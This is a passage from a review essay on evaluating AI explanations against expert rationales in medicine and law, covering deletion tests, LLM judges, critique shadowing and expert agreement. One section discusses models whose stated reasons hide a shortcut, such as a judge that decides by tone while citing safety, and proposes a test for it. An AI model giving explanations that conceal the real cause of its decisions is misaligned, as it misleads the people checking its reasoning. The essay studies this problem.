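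Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test with six models, most of them small, on 150 exam questions. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23 percent of the time overall, 21 percent for correct answers and 40 percent for wrong ones. They conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalize them. But an answer may also stay the same because one clue is enough without the others, as in the case of the newborn with a heart defect, especially if the question is easy. The pathology classifiers likewise kept most of their accuracy without the specialists' highlights.

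Random variation is another problem for this test. OpenBioLLM, one of the six models, gave the same answer in only 73 percent of repeated runs on an unchanged question. Its answer therefore changed about as often without a deletion (27 percent) as after one (28 percent). MedGemma's results are more convincing, because its answer changed 4 percent of the time without a deletion and 23 percent of the time after one. In the newborn's case, the test counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept whose deletion changed the answer, although it was the model's own conclusion and does not appear in the question as printed. Repeating the unchanged question, and deleting details the model had not cited, would show how many changes are due to chance. Deleting several clues together would show whether they can replace one another.

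In a third test, people use the model's explanation to predict what it would decide if the case were changed. Suppose the model advises against metformin and explains that the drug builds up at an eGFR below 30. Testers could show people this explanation and ask what the model would advise at an eGFR of 45, or if the daughter mentioned that a friend takes the drug without trouble. They would then ask the model both questions. A second group would make the same predictions without the explanation, since people who know the medicine can often guess the answer. The most useful cases are those where the model gives bad advice, because medical knowledge won't help people predict it. If the explanation doesn't help them either, it has left out something that matters.

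### Could training on rationales hide the real cause?

Training on expert rationales could make unfaithful explanations harder to detect. An expert's rationale describes what should lead to a decision, and training rewards the model for matching it. The model earns the same reward for its explanation even if it decides by a shortcut. Suppose a model judge prefers the safer of two answers about metformin only because that answer has a warmer tone. Before training, the judge might cite the tone, which would alert a reader. After training, it may write that the other answer is unsafe at an eGFR of 24, while still deciding by tone.

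This argument is consistent with the earlier rationale-consistency experiments, in which the most accurate judge also contradicted its own reasons most often. The sepsis system is a clearer case because its rationale model learned to justify whatever treatment it receives as input.

However, training on reasons can also change how a model decides. The judges trained on human reasons improved on questions with objectively right answers, so they probably relied less on shortcuts. To test which effect is stronger, researchers could give two models the same shortcut, train one on labels and the other on labels with expert rationales, and then plant the cue that triggers it. If the second model followed the cue as often as the first but mentioned it less, training on rationales would have hidden the cause of its decisions.

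A common reply is that what caused the model's decision matters less if people can check the stated reasons against the record. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, built a system around such checks. One model copies the sentences in an investigator's report that bear on 18 expert-chosen features, such as injection equipment at the scene. A second model reads these sentences along with the full report and predicts whether the death was an overdose. Because the sentences are verbatim, an expert can verify them in seconds and correct the selection before the second model makes its prediction. The best version had a macro F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for a rule-based system that needs manual annotation.

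Accurate evidence still did not ensure a correct decision. In one case, the system extracted mentions of a cut straw, a loose pill and powder that looked like crushed pills, along with the family's denial of drug use. It wrongly predicted that the death was not an overdose. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model gave too much weight to the family's denial. They could test this by deleting the denial and rerunning the prediction.

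In a stricter design, the second model sees only the extracted sentences, so nothing else in the report can influence its decision, though an expert still can't tell how the model weighed those sentences. With Qwen3 as the second model, this design lowered macro F1 from 0.83 to 0.77, about the same as its score with the full report alone.

Checking the model's reasons against the record can therefore protect the current patient, because if the reasons are true and sufficient, the decision is sound whatever produced it. But the check can't show how the model will treat the next patient, whose chart may lack those reasons and still contain the shortcut.

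## Court cases: lawyers' reasons as a test of models and judges

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated a right, such as the right to a fair trial. A model can learn to predict these decisions from the facts of a case, and a lawyer can check whether the facts it relied on would justify the outcome. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) ran this check and then tested whether language model judges could replace the lawyer.

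### Extracting a classifier's reasons

The classifier is LEGAL-BERT, a small language model pretrained on legal text. The researchers trained and tested it on 3,146 cases, half with a violation and half without. They built this collection because older ones contained serious errors. In one of them, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were labelled correctly. Most of the others were complaints that the Court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation. On the new test cases, the classifier had an F1 of 0.77, where guessing would score about 0.5.

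LEGAL-BERT outputs only a label, so the researchers used two methods to find the words behind it:

- MaRC gives each word a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights until the heavily weighted words alone produce the same prediction and the remaining words no longer do. It also favours short selections and unbroken passages.
- ISR scores the words with seven simpler methods and tries passages of different lengths. For each case, it keeps the combination whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

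The researchers scored the passages for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two measures from the cancer registry study, and rescaled both against a blank text. Suppose the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 from the full facts, 0.75 from the passages alone and 0.50 from a blank text. Sufficiency is then 0.85 for the passages and 0.60 for the blank text. Normalized sufficiency is the share of the possible improvement over the blank text that the passages achieve, which is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63.

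| Passages | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1 from the passages alone | F1 without the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Good passages should score high in the first three columns and low in the last. MaRC is clearly ahead on the two normalized measures, but it optimizes its weights for almost exactly what they measure. ISR selects passages by the effect of removing them, and its passages clearly beat random ones only on comprehensiveness.

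The F1 scores are less impressive. When the classifier sees only MaRC's passages, its F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.58, not far above its score on random passages. Deleting random passages also lowers F1 to 0.54, so much of the drop may come from disrupting the text, regardless of which words are removed. The researchers therefore also removed equal shares of words and retrained the classifier on the remaining text. In that test, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best method.

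### Why the lawyer rejected the passages

For the human test, a lawyer called Expert A read the facts of ten cases, knowing that the Court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then saw only the passages chosen by Expert A, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one. Expert B answered no to both questions for nine of ISR's ten sets and seven of MaRC's.

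One of the cases, *Malayevy v. Russia*, concerns a flat in Moscow and an eviction. ISR's 25 passages include "the city . 6 . on an", ". f . sold the" and "000 . 8 . on 28". Expert B commented, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

More than half of these fragments span a paragraph number. The classifier may really respond to numbering and punctuation, or ISR may overestimate their influence. Expert B's verdict can't show which, because it concerns plausibility, and a meaningless fragment could still be what the classifier relied on.

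Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which preserved the order of events. These passages were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), so the lawyer's advantage did not come from showing more text, but it may come partly from showing complete sentences. Expert B noticed that the passages the methods extracted sometimes stopped just before a decisive word. Extending each fragment to the full sentence would show whether the methods had selected the wrong part of the text or had selected the right part but cut it badly.

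This assessment covered only ten cases and had one assessor, but an earlier round suggests that other lawyers would agree. In that round, four legal experts assessed individual passages from five other cases. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported a violation. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's.

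### Putting the expert's comments in the prompt

Expert evaluation cost Namazov and colleagues thousands of euros, so they tested whether language models could replace Expert B. Three open models, all now old, judged the same 30 sets of passages. In one condition, the prompt contained only instructions. The other two added Expert B's verdicts and comments on four other cases about the same right, either in the original, brief wording or in a polished version. The table shows the models' agreement with Expert B (kappa) on whether the passages were sufficient, with 95 percent intervals.

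| Judge | No examples | Original comments | Polished comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.55) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.19 (−0.16 to 0.53) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | 0.21 (−0.13 to 0.53) |

Llama without the expert's comments had the highest agreement. The comments may have helped Gemma, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the comments helped or harmed any of the three judges. Polishing the wording made almost no difference. Agreement was even lower on whether the passages supported a violation, between 0.03 and 0.15 for all three judges with examples.

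The examples made the judges agree more with each other. On sufficiency, kappa between Mixtral and Gemma rose from 0.19 without examples to 0.52 with the original comments and 0.87 with the polished ones. Yet each model's kappa with Expert B was still only about 0.2. A developer who measured quality by agreement between judges would have wrongly concluded that the polished comments worked very well.

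Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 rate how comprehensively models had handled each step of the reasoning in cases from the same Court. Their ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the consensus of three human annotators. But the annotators gave similar ratings throughout, which left little variation for a judge to match.

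The same lack of variation makes agreement among the annotators hard to interpret. They agreed on whether a step was present 97 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.14. By these figures, chance alone would produce about 96.5 percent agreement, presumably because nearly every step was present.

### Expert critiques as prompt examples in practice

Software companies use the same method, called "critique shadowing". In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain recommends having one principal expert mark each answer pass or fail and explain why in a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. Developers put some of the critiques in a model judge's prompt, compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's on more examples, and revise the prompt until the two agree well enough. Husain starts with about 30 examples and adds more until no new kinds of failure appear.

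His main example is Honeycomb, a company whose software turns plain-language requests into database queries. A user asked for the slowest trace, the record of the slowest single operation. The model's query looked up the longest duration but did not group the results by trace. In the critique, the expert explains that the query therefore shows how the maximum changes over time and never identifies the trace. This gives the judge something specific to check next time, which a bare "fail" would not.

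After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with Honeycomb's expert more than 90 percent of the time. About half of the queries were bad, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8, far above the results for the Court. The gap is understandable because whether a query answers a request is a narrower question than whether facts establish a human rights violation. Husain also uses the strongest model he can afford and warns against terse critiques, whereas Expert B's comments were brief and the judges were weak.

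The Honeycomb result is still weak evidence that the critiques themselves helped, because Husain reports no comparison with a prompt that contained only the verdicts. The expert also read the judge's critiques between rounds, and said they made him realize he had judged some borderline cases inconsistently. So some of the agreement may come from the expert moving towards the judge. That shift could be a real improvement in his standards or another case of anchoring.

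Databricks' *MemAlign* makes the missing comparison between labels and written feedback, although the company offers the method as a product. The system turns expert feedback into general guidelines and adds them to the judge's prompt, along with the most relevant stored examples. On one criterion, whether an answer interprets technical terms correctly, the researchers gave labels, written feedback or both to GPT-4.1 mini. Feedback worked slightly better than labels with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. Databricks concludes that experts with time for only a handful of examples should explain their reasoning, and that labels alone may otherwise be enough.

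### PROSLEX: the right statute for the wrong reason

Criminal law gives experts a more concrete task, because a statute defines what has to be true for it to apply. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,623 annotated documents from the Supreme Court of India, covering seven sections of the Indian Penal Code, including those on murder, rioting and cheating. For each section, two postgraduate legal experts selected cases in which the court had upheld the charge, and highlighted the facts that made the section applicable. The dataset has 7,450 of these highlights, which are extractive rationales, though the paper calls them explanations.

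Four language models then predicted the statutes and explained their choices. The researchers compared the explanations with the experts' highlights, using BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences. Legal experts also rated 49 results per model on a scale from 0, for an explanation that was irrelevant to the predicted statute or contradicted it, to 4, for one that fully supported it.

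| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Average expert rating | Results rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 3.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.15 | 0.46 | 3.83 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3.51 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 3.16 | 10 |

GPT-4 came first on every measure, but the other models ranked differently on text similarity than in the experts' scores. Llama was second on text similarity, but the experts scored it lowest. They scored DeepSeek almost as high as GPT-4, although its text similarity was low.

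Llama came last because the experts gave it zero in ten cases, a fifth of the total, including some in which it produced no explanation. Its other 39 results average 3.97, slightly above GPT-4's overall average, so the explanations it did produce were not generally worse. Similarity scores averaged over a whole test set can hide such outright failures.

The two measures also assess different things. Text similarity compares an explanation with the highlighted facts, so a model scores lower if it paraphrases those facts or cites other valid evidence. Experts rate only how well the explanation fits the predicted statute, so an explanation for a wrong answer can get full marks, as in the triage study.

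In one case, GPT-4 correctly predicted the section on rioting but cited a scuffle at a hospital as its reason. The experts highlighted a different passage, in which the accused led a group that assaulted a doctor and threatened other staff. Rioting requires a group acting together, so a fight alone is not enough.

Expert ratings need checking too. Section 201 concerns destroying evidence of a crime. In the paper's list of rated examples, the statement that part of a severed head "was handed over to the accused" gets 0 as a reason for this section, while a statement about claimants who wanted 12 percent additional compensation gets 4. The two scores look swapped.

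### When competent lawyers give different reasons

All these tests use some expert's reasons as the standard. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) measured how far two experts in human rights law agreed in their reasons. Both read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court, predicted the outcome for each right at issue and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 case-right pairs, kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

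The classifiers tested in the same study had a kappa of about 0.12 with one expert and 0.09 with the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two experts had a kappa of only 0.24 with each other.

Some of the disagreement came from an imprecise question. Article 6, on fair trials, has many parts, and the experts did not know which part the applicant had invoked. Their kappa averaged 0.15 on Article 6 and 0.26 on other rights. Kappa was 0.09 for secondary complaints that the Court's database had omitted, compared with 0.28 for the rest. Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs. Clearer instructions could reduce this kind of disagreement, but they can't remove disagreement that arises because the law allows more than one argument.

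Xu and colleagues also report the surprising result that the experts' highlights agreed more when their predicted outcomes differed (0.34) than when they matched (0.23). They suggest that the experts chose the same facts but interpreted them differently. The finding is uncertain, because the paper's description of how it coded the predictions implies that 0.34 belongs to the cases where the predictions matched. Even if the finding is wrong, highlights have a general weakness, because two lawyers can mark the same sentence for opposite reasons and only free text would show it.

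Experts agree much more when they check reasons someone else has listed. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts judged whether answers to professional questions met given criteria, and their kappa was 0.59. The kappa between language model judges and the same experts was 0.54 to 0.61. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) divided legal answers into fixed points before two reviewers assessed them, which improved their agreement on correctness by 11 percent. But this only moves the disagreement to the earlier choice of what to list.

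Critique shadowing relies on a single expert to keep the scores consistent, as Willison (2024) explains in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*. This costs little and makes sense where that person is entitled to set the standard, as Honeycomb's expert was for its product. In a human rights case, that authority belongs to the Court rather than to any individual lawyer. The Court publishes its reasons, but both studies gave their experts only the facts. The facts cited in the Court's reasoning would be a useful third reference. With one expert, a model also gets no credit for a reason that an equally competent colleague would have given.

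MedThink-Bench had a third expert settle disagreements between two physicians, and PROSLEX used a similar procedure. The highlights from PROSLEX's two annotators had an average ROUGE-L of 0.79, which is not comparable with kappa because ROUGE-L does not correct for chance. A senior expert reviewed the pairs of highlights that scored below 0.75, about 37 percent of the total. Annotation cost 94 rupees per document in total, roughly a dollar.

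Discussion takes more time. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, four annotators judged whether one workplace concept was essential to another, and they agreed unanimously on only 22 percent of 973 pairs. Settling the rest by discussion took about four minutes per pair, or 50 hours in total (200 working hours if all four attended). Much of the disagreement came from vague categories such as "significant" and "beneficial", which the team replaced with frequencies such as "always" and "usually".

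When the annotators reviewed 16 cases in which a model's answer differed from the consensus, they agreed with the model every time. They had read the model's reasoning first, so this may overstate how often the consensus was wrong.

Keeping each expert's rationale separate avoids forcing a compromise. Suppose one lawyer objects to an eviction because the proceedings took ten years, and another because the family had nowhere to go. An answer key that keeps only the points they share would be empty, although either reason might be sound. Keeping several rationales requires at least twice the annotation and a more complicated scoring rule. If a model gets credit for matching any one expert, adding experts can raise its score but never lower it, and a single careless rationale can validate a bad answer. If the model has to match all of them, it loses credit wherever the experts disagree, as the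 experts themselves would.

Developers could instead build a separate judge from each lawyer's critiques and report where the judges differ. By Husain's rule of thumb, three lawyers would together have to write about 90 critiques to start with. Checking the judges would take far more work. With 30 sets of passages, the interval for Llama's agreement with Expert B extended about 0.33 in each direction. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 0.1 in each direction would take about 330 sets per lawyer. Someone would also still have to decide the cases on which the judges disagree.

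None of these choices helps with faithfulness, on which clinicians in the intensive care study agreed no better than chance. For plausibility, a small pilot can show which choice is worth paying for. Two lawyers would write free-text reasons for the same few dozen cases and then discuss their differences. If they had understood the question differently, the developers can rewrite the instructions and ask again. The answer key should keep both reasons for any case where the lawyers still disagree about the law.
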